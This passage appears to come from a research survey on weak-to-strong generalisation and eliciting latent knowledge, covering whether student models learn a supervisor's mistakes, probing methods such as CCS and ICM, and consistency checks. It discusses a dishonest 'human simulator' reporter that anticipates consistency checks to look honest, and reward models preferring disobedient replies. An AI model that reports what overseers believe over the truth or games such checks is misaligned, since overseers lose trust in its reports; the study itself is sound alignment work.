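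The code reviewer example shows a more ordinary reason why simulation can take little computation. To find the bug, a student has to follow what the deletion step does to an unsorted list, but it can predict the verdict of a reviewer who trusts the comment just by reading the comment. People are often fooled because they skip work, and a model can skip the same work when it predicts their conclusion.

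Christiano and colleagues also consider checking a reporter's answers against one another across different inputs. Suppose that a harmless-looking pattern of memory access leads to camera tampering about half the time, but people don't know this. When the pattern occurs and the diamond seems safe, a simulated person can't tell whether the cause is tampering or a successful defence. The human simulator then treats the two as rival explanations, so its answers show a suspicious negative correlation between them. A penalty on such correlations would favour the translator. But a dishonest reporter can play what they call the "look consistent game", anticipating the checks and adjusting its answers until the correlation disappears. They suspect that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. The strategy might also take little extra computation,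 because a model only somewhat larger than the person's could reveal where the person goes wrong. They regard this argument as far from conclusive.

These replies show only that each penalty fails for some conceivable predictor. That is enough for Christiano and colleagues to reject a penalty, because they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons. A penalty rejected this way may still help with an actual language model, and in practice they would use several of these penalties together. Christiano put the chance that any method works in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

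### Positions taken in 2025 and 2026

More recent theoretical work often assumes an answer to this question. Somerstep and colleagues' (2025) method for learning from a biased supervisor in effect assumes that the human simulator isn't available. In Li and Cai's (2026) linear models, by contrast, a student inherits any of the supervisor's errors that it can represent.

If that result extends to language models, the reassuring trend with size that Burns and colleagues found may not last. Their students struggled to imitate small models, but a student that is better at predicting its supervisor could also learn more of the supervisor's errors. This could also happen with model supervisors if enough of their output is in the student's pretraining data.

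## Experiments on what students learn from systematic errors

To test whether a student copies its supervisor's mistakes, researchers can train it on labels they have made wrong in a known pattern, then check whether its answers match the pattern or the correct labels. Burns and colleagues ran several such tests in 2023, alongside their main experiments.

### Mistakes the student can copy exactly

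One test used SciQ, a collection of science questions, each paired with a right or wrong answer. Burns and colleagues ran these items through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and saved the list of numbers the model used to represent each one. The supervisors and students were all linear probes that read these lists. A supervisor could read only the first part of a list, such as the first 300 numbers, while the student could read more. The student could copy its supervisor perfectly by giving the extra numbers no weight.

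The supervisors learned from true answers to 10,000 items, and 13,000 other items were left for the students. The students' labels came in three versions:

1. The supervisor's own answers. Students hardly improved on these labels, and agreed with them far more often than the labels were right.
2. The true answers, with enough random flips to give the same error rate. Students became much more accurate than the labels.
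3. The answers of the probe that read 300 numbers, with random flips added. Students got back to roughly the accuracy that this probe had before the flips.

The third version is close to the earlier example with 1,000 questions. Here h is the probe's answer before the flips, and the students' accuracy suggests that they learned roughly h.

The first result fits the theory of Li and Cai, in which a linear student inherits the errors it can represent. A supervisor's accuracy can so be a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The sets differ only in whether the student can represent the larger part of their error. This result is mathematical and doesn't involve neighbouring inputs.

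Burns and colleagues didn't measure how consistent the SciQ probes were under rewording. The supervisor and the student were linear functions of the same representation, so there is no obvious reason a student that copied its supervisor would be less consistent than one that learned the truth.

### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

In another test, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models instead of probes. For each dataset they made six sets of labels, all with the same error rate:

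- the predictions of a small model, as in the main experiments
- true answers, flipped at random
- true answers, flipped for the longest inputs
- true answers, flipped for the shortest inputs
- true answers, flipped where the large model trained on true answers was least confident
- true answers, flipped where that model was right and most confident

The PGR varied widely between the sets, so the labels' error rate alone is a poor predictor of what a student will learn. The fifth set somewhat resembles the labels of a reviewer who misjudges only the hardest programs. An adversary might choose the sixth set, because its labels are wrong where a good student would find the truth most easily.

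The kind of mistake also affected how quickly students learned it. Students trained on a small model's labels often improved at first and then picked up the supervisor's errors. When the labels were wrong on the longest inputs, students picked up the errors much faster. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training. A training length that suits one supervisor could therefore be far too long for another, which is a problem for theories of correction that rely on early stopping.

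A student that learns the length pattern reports the truth on most inputs and the opposite on long ones. A consistency penalty could help only a little. A shorter paraphrase of an input just above the length cutoff would get a different label, but paraphrases of a very long input would all still be long and so get the same label. Burns and colleagues didn't try a consistency penalty on these labels.

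They warn that random mistakes make it easy to get impressive results. Human errors are unlikely to be random, so such results may not carry over to human supervisors.

### Putting the supervisor's answer in the question

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to every input, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" (or "incorrect"). A student could then match the supervisor perfectly by repeating the verdict.

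The improvement over the supervisor almost disappeared. With ordinary training, the average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8, although several tasks still improved noticeably.

A student can repeat the stated verdict without learning the truth or modeling the supervisor's thinking. This rule reproduces the supervisor's verdicts exactly, including any mistakes, and stays consistent under every rewording that leaves the stated verdict in place. The misleading comment in the sorting program offers a similar shortcut. Real programs don't always state the reviewer's verdict, so the experiment shows the worst case rather than the typical one.

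### Larger students copied fewer of a small model's mistakes

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors on the language tasks in the main experiments. Burns and colleagues found the same trend when they compared probabilities instead of final answers.

On chess puzzles and in reward modelling, agreement also fell as students got larger. But less agreement doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. With the smallest chess supervisors, larger students were hardly more accurate than smaller ones.

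The errors of small models may simply be hard for large ones to imitate. Burns and colleagues point to similar findings by Furlanello and colleagues (2018) and Stanton and colleagues (2021) on distillation, where one model learns to match another's outputs. This difficulty might also explain why Burns and colleagues saw no significant improvement from some standard remedies for overfitting: dropout, stronger weight decay and LoRA, a method that restricts how far fine-tuning can change a model. These methods have little copying to prevent if the student is already bad at copying its supervisor.

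For the same reason, they warn that copying may be a bigger problem with human supervisors, whom future models will probably predict well. The SciQ probes and the inputs with stated verdicts support this warning, because in both tests the supervisor was easy to predict and the students improved very little.

Another worry was that the pretraining text already contained good human answers to similar questions. A test on images avoids this problem. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier, and the students were linear probes on DINO models, which had learned from pictures without any labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. The best student reached 64.2%, and the same kind of probe trained on true labels reached 74.9%. So a student can outperform its supervisor even if its pretraining contained no human answers. The test doesn't show how a student would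 do with a supervisor whose mistakes are easy to predict.

### The paraphrase penalty that made no difference

As mentioned earlier, Burns and colleagues saw no improvement when they penalised students for changing their answers on rephrased inputs. There are several possible explanations:

- The students may already have been consistent on most rephrased inputs, so there was little to penalise.
- The supervisor's mistakes may have survived the rewording, so that the penalty didn't count against them.
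- The rephrasings may have been unsuitable. If they stayed very close to the originals, they would have produced few crossing pairs. If they changed the true answer, the penalty would have punished correct predictions. For instance, one of the 22 datasets in the main experiments, CoLA, asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and a model that rephrases an ungrammatical sentence may well repair it. (The paper doesn't say which datasets this test used.)
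- The penalty may have made the students more consistent without making them more accurate. When a student is right about one version and wrong about the other, it can become consistent by getting both wrong.
- The method may work with better tuning or on other datasets.

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how often the students changed their answers with and without the penalty, and how often the supervisor would have changed its labels for the rephrased inputs. The paper gives neither figure. The result is some evidence that a simple consistency penalty isn't enough, but it's weak evidence about whether consistency drives correction in general.

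### Misleading backgrounds

A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually goes along with the right answer but doesn't determine it. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can do well by using the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what happens when the supervisor has learned from data like this.

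Their theory compares the share of unusual cases, such as cows in a desert, in the supervisor's training data with the share in the data that the supervisor labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, the student always improves on its supervisor, given enough pseudolabels. If they differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited pseudolabels, and the gain tends to shrink as the squared difference grows. For example, shares of 5% and 45% give a squared difference sixteen times as large as shares of 5% and 15%. The squared difference is the same whichever share is larger, so giving the student a more balanced set of pictures than the supervisor had doesn't guarantee an improvement.

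Liu and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic regression problems and real classification tasks support the theory. As a remedy, they propose retraining the student after the usual training, using only the examples where it is most confident and a loss that tolerates wrong labels better than the standard one. They found consistent and substantial gains in tests on three image benchmarks with ten supervisor-student pairs. Burns and colleagues saw no improvement from the same loss alone, so choosing the confident examples may matter, or the loss may work differently on images than on the tasks Burns and colleagues used.

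In this theory, supervisor and student could both learn the truth from enough correctly labelled data. The supervisor makes errors because it has too little data, and the student picks up part of those errors. A reviewer who would keep believing a false comment however many programs they saw has a different kind of error. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) studies supervisors with this kind of persistent bias. Like Somerstep and colleagues, it finds that more labels from such a supervisor don't remove the student's error. Neither the theory of Liu and colleagues nor their remedy uses consistency between neighbouring inputs.

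### Models that give Alice and Bob different answers

Sometimes a student learns both concepts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions. The training label was correct when "Alice" appeared in the input, but followed a systematically wrong rule when "Bob" appeared. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks 37 + 45 is 92. In the review dataset, he calls a text positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words, much like the keyword rule for film reviews.

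On most datasets, the models learned to answer differently for the two names, reporting y for Alice and h for Bob. Mallen and colleagues then tested whether the truth was still present in a model's activations while it gave Bob's answers. They trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

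The best probing method scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's labels (0.53) and one trained on true labels from Alice's questions (0.87). It worked best on the middle layers. In later layers, probes sometimes matched the answer the model was about to give. A model can therefore output h while its activations still contain y, at least when its training included y. Burns and colleagues cite a related finding by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in which biased training made models' outputs very biased but left the intended concept easy to read from their activations.

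Unlike the code reviewer's student, the quirky models also saw a second, reliable set of labels. They learned the correct answers under Alice's name during the same fine-tuning, which may have kept the truth easy to find. Bob's rules are also much cruder than a person's beliefs.

Some of Bob's mistakes were hard to teach. In the capital cities dataset, Bob picks the largest city of a region whether or not it's the capital. A probe trained on Bob's labels still scored 0.89 against the truth on hard questions, compared with 0.93 for the probe trained on true labels. Mallen and colleagues compare this to weak-to-strong generalisation, since the model seems to resist the wrong labels. The two scores may also be close because the largest city is often the capital. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) repeated the fine-tuning with newer models and measured how much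 changing the name affected their behaviour. The effect was small for several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so they hadn't fully learned Bob's errors.

This work addresses consistency only indirectly. In a variant of the experiment, Mallen and colleagues randomly gave each question one of at least ten differently worded templates. For one model, Mistral 7B, the average share of the gap recovered fell from 0.63 to 0.41. Most of the drop came from probes trained without labels, while most probes trained on labels changed little. This measures how well probes work when the wording varies, not whether the model gives the same answer to two wordings of one question. *MechELK* (2026), which also uses quirky models, defines a consistency score for paraphrases, but the score compares directions in the model's activations rather than its answers. A direction that tracks Bob's rule could therefore score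 as well as one that tracks the truth.

### Correct labels that fit two concepts

A student can also learn an unintended concept from correct labels if another rule fits them too. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to choose which of two replies follows an instruction better, then tested them on different kinds of instruction, using 69 pairs of training and test data. The labels were mostly correct. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels sampled.

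The reward models often did well on unfamiliar subjects. For example, a LLaMA-30B model trained on Python problems was right on 84% of American history questions. But carefully chosen tests showed that it hadn't learned to judge only whether a reply follows the instruction. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the model preferred a disobedient reply if the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. It also favoured replies containing common human misconceptions and reasoning errors.

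Clymer and colleagues compared the trained model with a simple rule that always chooses the reply the pretrained model considers more likely as text. The trained model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples and with the correct answer on 66%. The reason is unclear. If the model had learned the rule from its training labels, it should have followed the rule more when the rule fitted those labels better, but this relationship was weak. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable human persona, may be more salient to the model, but they describe their evidence for this as weak.

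Size had a different effect here than in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. Across models from 3 to 30 billion parameters, larger ones shared more of their mistakes with the rule. On average, accuracy on the tests designed to expose unintended concepts did not improve with size. The two findings are compatible, because a small model's peculiar errors may be harder to imitate than errors typical of human writing. If so, experiments with small supervisors are a poor guide to what students learn from human supervisors, as Burns and colleagues feared. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the labels here were mostly right and these reward models weren't copying a mistaken supervisor.

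The offer of $100 doesn't change which choice is correct, but it may change what a person would be tempted to do, so the model's response to it is more informative than its response to a paraphrase would be. These tests don't measure consistency between paraphrases.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found similar problems with newer models. In one experiment, they trained a linear probe on an easy task, using correctly labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used the probe to pick the right one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. In some versions, a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. In others, one solution had extra punctuation or was in a different tense. These changes were unrelated to which solution was right,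 but the most salient of them made the probe's choices less accurate.

They also used political statements that had one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Some of these methods use no labels, and the probe trained on easy tasks was unreliable even though its labels were correct. The experiments therefore test which concept is salient to a model rather than whether it copies wrong labels, and the salient concept was often something other than the truth.

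### Labels from people

Experiments with real human mistakes are more relevant but harder to interpret. Canavan and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which fine-tuning on erroneous human labels could make models worse. They also cite a 2025 paper by Wen and others in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people but not more accurate. One would expect the second result if training rewards whatever people believe.

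*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task on which pretrained models are much better than people. The model reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to say which the man wrote. When the researchers prompted the model with examples labeled by people, it didn't use its full ability. It may have adopted the stereotypes behind the labels, or the wrong examples may just have made the task less clear. Researchers could test this by checking the model's answers on the pairs that most people get wrong. A model that had learned what people believe would make its mistakes mainly on those pairs, while one that was merely confused would make mistakes on other pairs too.

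## Searching for truth by consistency alone

If labels can pass a supervisor's false beliefs on to a student, one solution is to use no labels. Several methods look for the true answers to a set of questions using only a pretrained model and a consistency requirement. These methods are the purest test of whether consistency can identify the truth, because they use almost no other information about which concept people want.

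### A probe trained on statements and their negations

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known of these methods, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate people will repeat their errors but may still represent the truth internally, because the truth is useful for many tasks. The truth also obeys logical rules, such as that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and they expected few other features of a language model to do so.

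CCS works as follows:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair of statements, x⁺ and x⁻, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both statements through the model and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements. This normalisation removes the most obvious difference within a pair, which is the last word.
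4. Train a linear probe that turns each normalised activation into a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true.

The probe minimises the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every statement, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Outputting 0.5 for both statements gives a loss of 0.25, while outputting 1 and 0 gives a loss of zero.

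The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns, Ye and colleagues scored both readings against the true answers and kept the more accurate one, though they also describe a way to choose that, in principle, doesn't need labels.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on true labels was right 83.7% of the time. In another test, the researchers put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS can find correct answers inside a model whose outputs are wrong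 comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

### Every yes-or-no rule has a perfect score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss can't single out the truth. For any rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to each question, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 for the statement that agrees with the rule and 0 for the other.

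Suppose program A is correct, and program B is the one that deletes duplicates before sorting and fools the reviewer. These two programs give four statements. The table shows the outputs of three probes, one following the truth, one following the reviewer's belief, and one following a coin flip that came up tails for A and heads for B.

| Statement | Truth | Reviewer's belief | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
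| Program A is correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program A is incorrect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Program B is correct | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Program B is incorrect | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CCS loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column, the two outputs for each program add up to 1 and one of them is zero. The same construction works for 1,000 questions, so all 2^1,000 ways of answering them have a perfect score.

A second theorem covers probes with less confident outputs. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for "Program A is correct" and 0.2 for "Program A is incorrect". Replacing each output p with 1 − p gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it only counts outputs near 0. Farquhar and colleagues also count outputs near 1, so that the reversal leaves this loss unchanged too. The same reversal works for any choice of questions,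 so for every probe and every possible set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues add that training won't necessarily find them. A linear probe can only follow rules that the model's activations already separate, and labeling each program by a coin toss is unlikely to be one of them. Which of the available rules a probe learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues see no theoretical reason why the probe should learn the truth.

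### Banana, Shed and Alice

They then tested what CCS finds in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one experiment they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts about film reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values. The probes classified the reviews well on the original prompts. On the altered prompts their accuracy was 50%, the level of chance, and many of them separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with 100% accuracy.

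A second experiment added an opinion instead of a word. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's stated opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment.

In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a passage. The prompt never stated Alice's opinion about the passage, but it did state that she always answers wrongly when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. When the topic was a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give. On other topics, the probes did fairly well.

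Farquhar and colleagues say they don't know whether the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs, which would make them something like the human simulator. In the second experiment, a probe could get the same score by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. The results also depended on the model. T5-FLAN-XXL, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the random words and followed Alice only after she repeated herself several times. It stayed accurate in the third experiment.

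The consistency loss may not be doing much of the work in CCS anyway. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which here simply finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Let X and Y be the positions of the two statements of a pair along some direction. Both average zero after normalisation, so the variance of their difference is

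E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which makes a probe confident. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. A prominent direction in the differences therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents.

### Removing distractions one cluster at a time

A random word is the same in both statements of a pair, so it should fail a test of negation. Laurito and colleagues suggest that it passes because the model also represents combinations of features. Suppose one combination is +1 when a prompt ends in "positive" and "Banana" or in "negative" and "Shed", and −1 otherwise. For a Banana review, the "positive" statement has the value +1 and the "negative" statement −1. For a Shed review, the values are reversed. A probe that uses this value is perfectly consistent, but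 it classifies every Banana review as positive and every Shed review as negative. Normalisation doesn't remove the combination, because its average over all the "positive" statements is zero.

Their remedy, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each pair. The average keeps what the statements share, such as the word "Banana", and cancels what reverses between them. The method then groups similar averages into clusters and normalises the activations within each cluster. Among the Banana reviews, every "positive" statement has the value +1, so subtracting the average leaves zero and removes the distraction. The difference between true and false statements remains, because only about half of the "positive" statements in the cluster are true.

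On the model Mistral 7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 with random words, and from 0.56 to 0.77 with Alice's stated opinion. Probes trained on true labels reached 0.94 and 0.85, respectively. Laurito and colleagues also found the problem milder than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Only a few of their probes on Mistral 7B matched Alice's opinion, and they couldn't reproduce the experiment about companies on any of three models.

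Cluster normalisation could remove Alice's opinion because the prompt states it identically in both halves of a pair. But when a supervisor's belief has to be predicted, it reverses between the two halves, just as the truth does. Averaging the pair cancels both, and cluster normalisation cannot remove one and keep the other.

Laurito and colleagues themselves stress that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge. They tested it on claims that included common misconceptions. The accuracy of CCS was 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with one that presented the answers as those of a careful professor. With cluster normalisation it was 0.65 and 0.76. (Most of the gain doesn't need the professor, since the same instructions without him gave 0.73 and 0.74.)

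### Labels that predict one another

A negation links only two statements about the same question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a method that links all the questions, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a complete set of labels D such that a pretrained model, shown all the other labels, could predict each one. The paper calls this mutual predictability and measures it by

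P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

where yᵢ is the label that the search has given to example xᵢ. Giving every example the same label would make the labels very predictable, so the method also counts contradictions, I(D). Two different answers to one mathematics problem can't both be true, for example, and two replies can't each be better than the other. The total score is w × P(D) − I(D), where w is a weight, usually between 20 and 50.

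Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the best score.
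4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | ICM | True or benchmark labels | Human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 67.0 |
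| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Telling which blog post a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | – |

The blog task is the one people do badly, with human annotators getting only 60% right. A student trained on ICM's labels was far more accurate, so avoiding human labels can avoid human errors. The result for chatbot replies is harder to interpret because the "correct" answer was a majority vote of four people. We can't tell from the score whether the student learned which reply was better or which one people would prefer.

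The simple logical check for contradictions contributed less than mutual predictability. Without it, ICM did only moderately worse on common misconceptions, but on chatbot replies it almost always gave every example the same label. The researchers also took true labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match ICM's accuracy, and models learned less from these than from ICM's labels. They suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the errors in ICM's labels probably follow a pattern.

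According to the paper, ICM can only find concepts that are already salient to the model. To demonstrate this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance. They also write that people would still have to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended.

The opposite failure matters more here, since an unintended concept may be more salient than the truth. Suppose ICM, with w = 20, has to label 100 statements, "this program is correct" and "this program is incorrect" for each of 50 programs, and the model can predict the reviewer's verdicts from one another slightly more easily than it can predict the true answers from one another.

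| Labels | Probability of each label given the others | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.95 | 0 | −103 |
| The reviewer's belief | 0.97 | 0 | −61 |
| "True" for every statement | 0.99 | 100 | −120 |

(The formula counts each of the 50 contradictory pairs twice.) Logical consistency rules out the third set of labels but doesn't distinguish between the first two. The choice between them depends on a difference of two percentage points in predictability, which comes from the model's pretraining.

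### Coherent answers that aren't about the truth

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization (2026)* supports this reading. It treats ICM and several similar methods as ways to make a model's answers jointly more likely, and proves that such self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. The guarantee therefore depends on what the model has already learned, and coherence is a way to use that knowledge.

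*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment (2026)* applied ICM to questions that have no single true answer. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer as different personas, and used ICM to label examples of each persona's views. On one set of opinion questions, prompts with these labels gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for prompts with the real answers. On another set, they gave 81.9%, compared with 81.0%. ICM brought no significant gain for the personas for Nigeria or Russia, and made the results for Brazil worse. But since ICM can recover the opinions of people who disagree with one another, it evidently doesn't pick out only the truth.

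In stress tests by Canavan and colleagues, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions. Most lost less than 5 points when extra punctuation was added, and less than 2 when the tense changed. Accuracy seems to fall further when the competing concept is more salient, but the researchers infer salience from the drop in accuracy and have no separate measure of it. Another concept also competed with the intended one in tests on online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

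Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, PCA and, instead of ICM itself, a related method that takes less compute and repeatedly prompts a model with its own previous labels. Averaging many probes, or combining CCS with labelled examples from an easy task, sometimes helped, but not reliably. They also point out that a company using such a method where it has no true answers to check against might not notice a failure until it caused serious harm.

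### From negations to neighbours

All these methods check consistency between a statement and its negation, or between the answers to different questions. The correction theorems instead concern consistency between an input and its rewordings. For that kind of consistency, Wei and colleagues proved that one can find the truth without labels, or very nearly.

In their unlabelled theorem, the learner chooses the classifier with the lowest inconsistency rate R(f), the share of inputs on which some permitted transformation changes the answer. Each possible answer must also occur on more than a certain share of inputs, namely R(f) times the larger of 2 and 2/(c − 1). Otherwise a classifier that always gave the same answer would win. The data must meet two conditions:

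- Each true class satisfies (½, c)-expansion for some c above 1, so sets of up to half the class have to expand.
- Transformations change the true answer on at most a share μ of inputs, and the smallest true class is larger than μ times the larger of 2 and 2/(c − 1).

The classifier's error is then at most μ times the larger of 2 and c/(c − 1). With c = 1.5 and μ = 0.5%, the bound is 1.5%.

The argument is simplest with two classes and μ equal to zero, so that the learner can be perfectly consistent. Suppose it gave some correct programs one answer and the rest the other. The smaller group would contain at most half of the correct programs, so by expansion it would have neighbours in the larger group. Neighbours would then have different answers, which contradicts perfect consistency. All correct programs therefore get the same answer and, by the same argument, all incorrect programs share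 an answer too. Since the learner must use both answers, it gives one to the correct programs and the other to the incorrect ones.

Consistency alone can't determine which class is which. The theorem measures error after matching the learner's answers to the true classes in whichever way gives the lowest error, so a classifier that calls every correct program "incorrect" and every incorrect one "correct" counts as perfect. CCS has the same ambiguity. This ambiguity is minor because a handful of reliable labels would resolve it.

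Expansion is much harder to obtain. Suppose half the company's programs sort lists and half encrypt files. No rewording turns one kind into the other, so a classifier that answers "yes" for sorting and "no" for encryption is perfectly consistent and uses both answers. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the correct sorting programs have no neighbours among the correct encryption programs. For it to apply, correctness must be the only consistent way to divide the programs.

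Labels weaken this requirement. If the two kinds of program were correct equally often, a rule based on topic would contradict about half the labels, so a student that fits the labels wouldn't learn it. The theorem with pseudolabels therefore requires expansion only of sets up to the size of the supervisor's errors, although by a factor above 3. But labels don't rule out the reviewer's belief, which fits them better than the truth does.

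Negation cannot support a theorem like this, because each statement is linked only to its own negation and nothing connects the answer for one program to the answer for another. Rewordings can form long chains, and a rule that chose an answer at random for each version of a program would fail the consistency test. The result that any rule can have a perfect score therefore doesn't carry over to neighbouring inputs. Mutual predictability does connect every question to every other, but through whatever the model finds predictable, whereas rewordings connect inputs that someone has reason to think share the same true answer.

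The problem of beliefs also arises here. A reviewer's settled belief usually passes both the negation and rewording tests. Farquhar and colleagues expect such beliefs to satisfy any other consistency property too, because representing what other people believe is useful to a capable model, and consistent beliefs have the same structure as knowledge. (For the same reason, they doubt that the features resembling truth are few enough to list and check.) Their experiments only partly support this conjecture, because it is unclear what the probes found in Alice's case.

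The experiment with random words provides little evidence about students that learn from labels. "Banana" and "Shed" were unrelated to the right answers, so a student that followed them would contradict about half its labels. If Alice were the supervisor, however, her opinion would match every label, as the stated verdicts did in the weak-to-strong experiment where students hardly improved on their supervisors.

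## Evidence that can separate truth from the supervisor's belief

A supervisor's settled belief about a statement usually stays the same when the statement is reworded and reverses when it is negated, just as the truth does. To learn the truth, a student therefore needs evidence that distinguishes the two. Some proposals supply new information, such as a reliable answer to a hard question. Others only change how much weight the student gives to information it already has, which helps only if the truth starts with some advantage over the belief.

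### Pairs that must have the same answer

Deleting a misleading comment can separate y from h, but renaming variables can't. The company doesn't need to know which comments are false, because it can delete all of them except the description of what the program should do. Computers ignore comments, so the code behaves the same and both versions have the same true answer. If the reviewer approves one version and rejects the other, the two form a crossing pair. A consistency requirement can count against h only if it includes such pairs.

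One objection is that a reviewer seems to need to know whether each of two programs is correct to certify that they share a true answer. A reviewer who knew that could fix the labels directly and would not need the pair. In the film-review experiment, for instance, Lang and colleagues needed true labels to filter out rewrites that had changed the verdict.

However, one can often certify that two answers match without knowing either of them. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, rearrange programs without any information about whether those programs do what their authors wanted. The company makes the second program from the first by steps known to preserve its behavior, so it avoids the problem of deciding whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, which no general procedure can solve. Similarly, if two cameras film the vault at the same moment, "Is the diamond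 there?" has the same answer for both videos, whatever that answer is. A thief who tampers with only one camera creates a conflict between the videos.

The objection therefore fails for code. It is still somewhat persuasive for questions such as whether a business plan is harmful, because it is hard to think of an edit that changes people's opinion of the plan but is certain to leave the true answer unchanged.

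A harder problem is that a crossing pair shows that one label is wrong but not which one. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 programs, each with and without comments. Comments fool the reviewer on 80 programs, but the reviewer spots the bug in 60 of these when the comments are removed. The reviewer also accepts 30 correct programs with comments but wrongly rejects them without. Ignoring slips, the verdict changes in 90 pairs, so at least 90 of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong. Always trusting the verdict without comments would be right in 60 of these pairs and wrong in 30.

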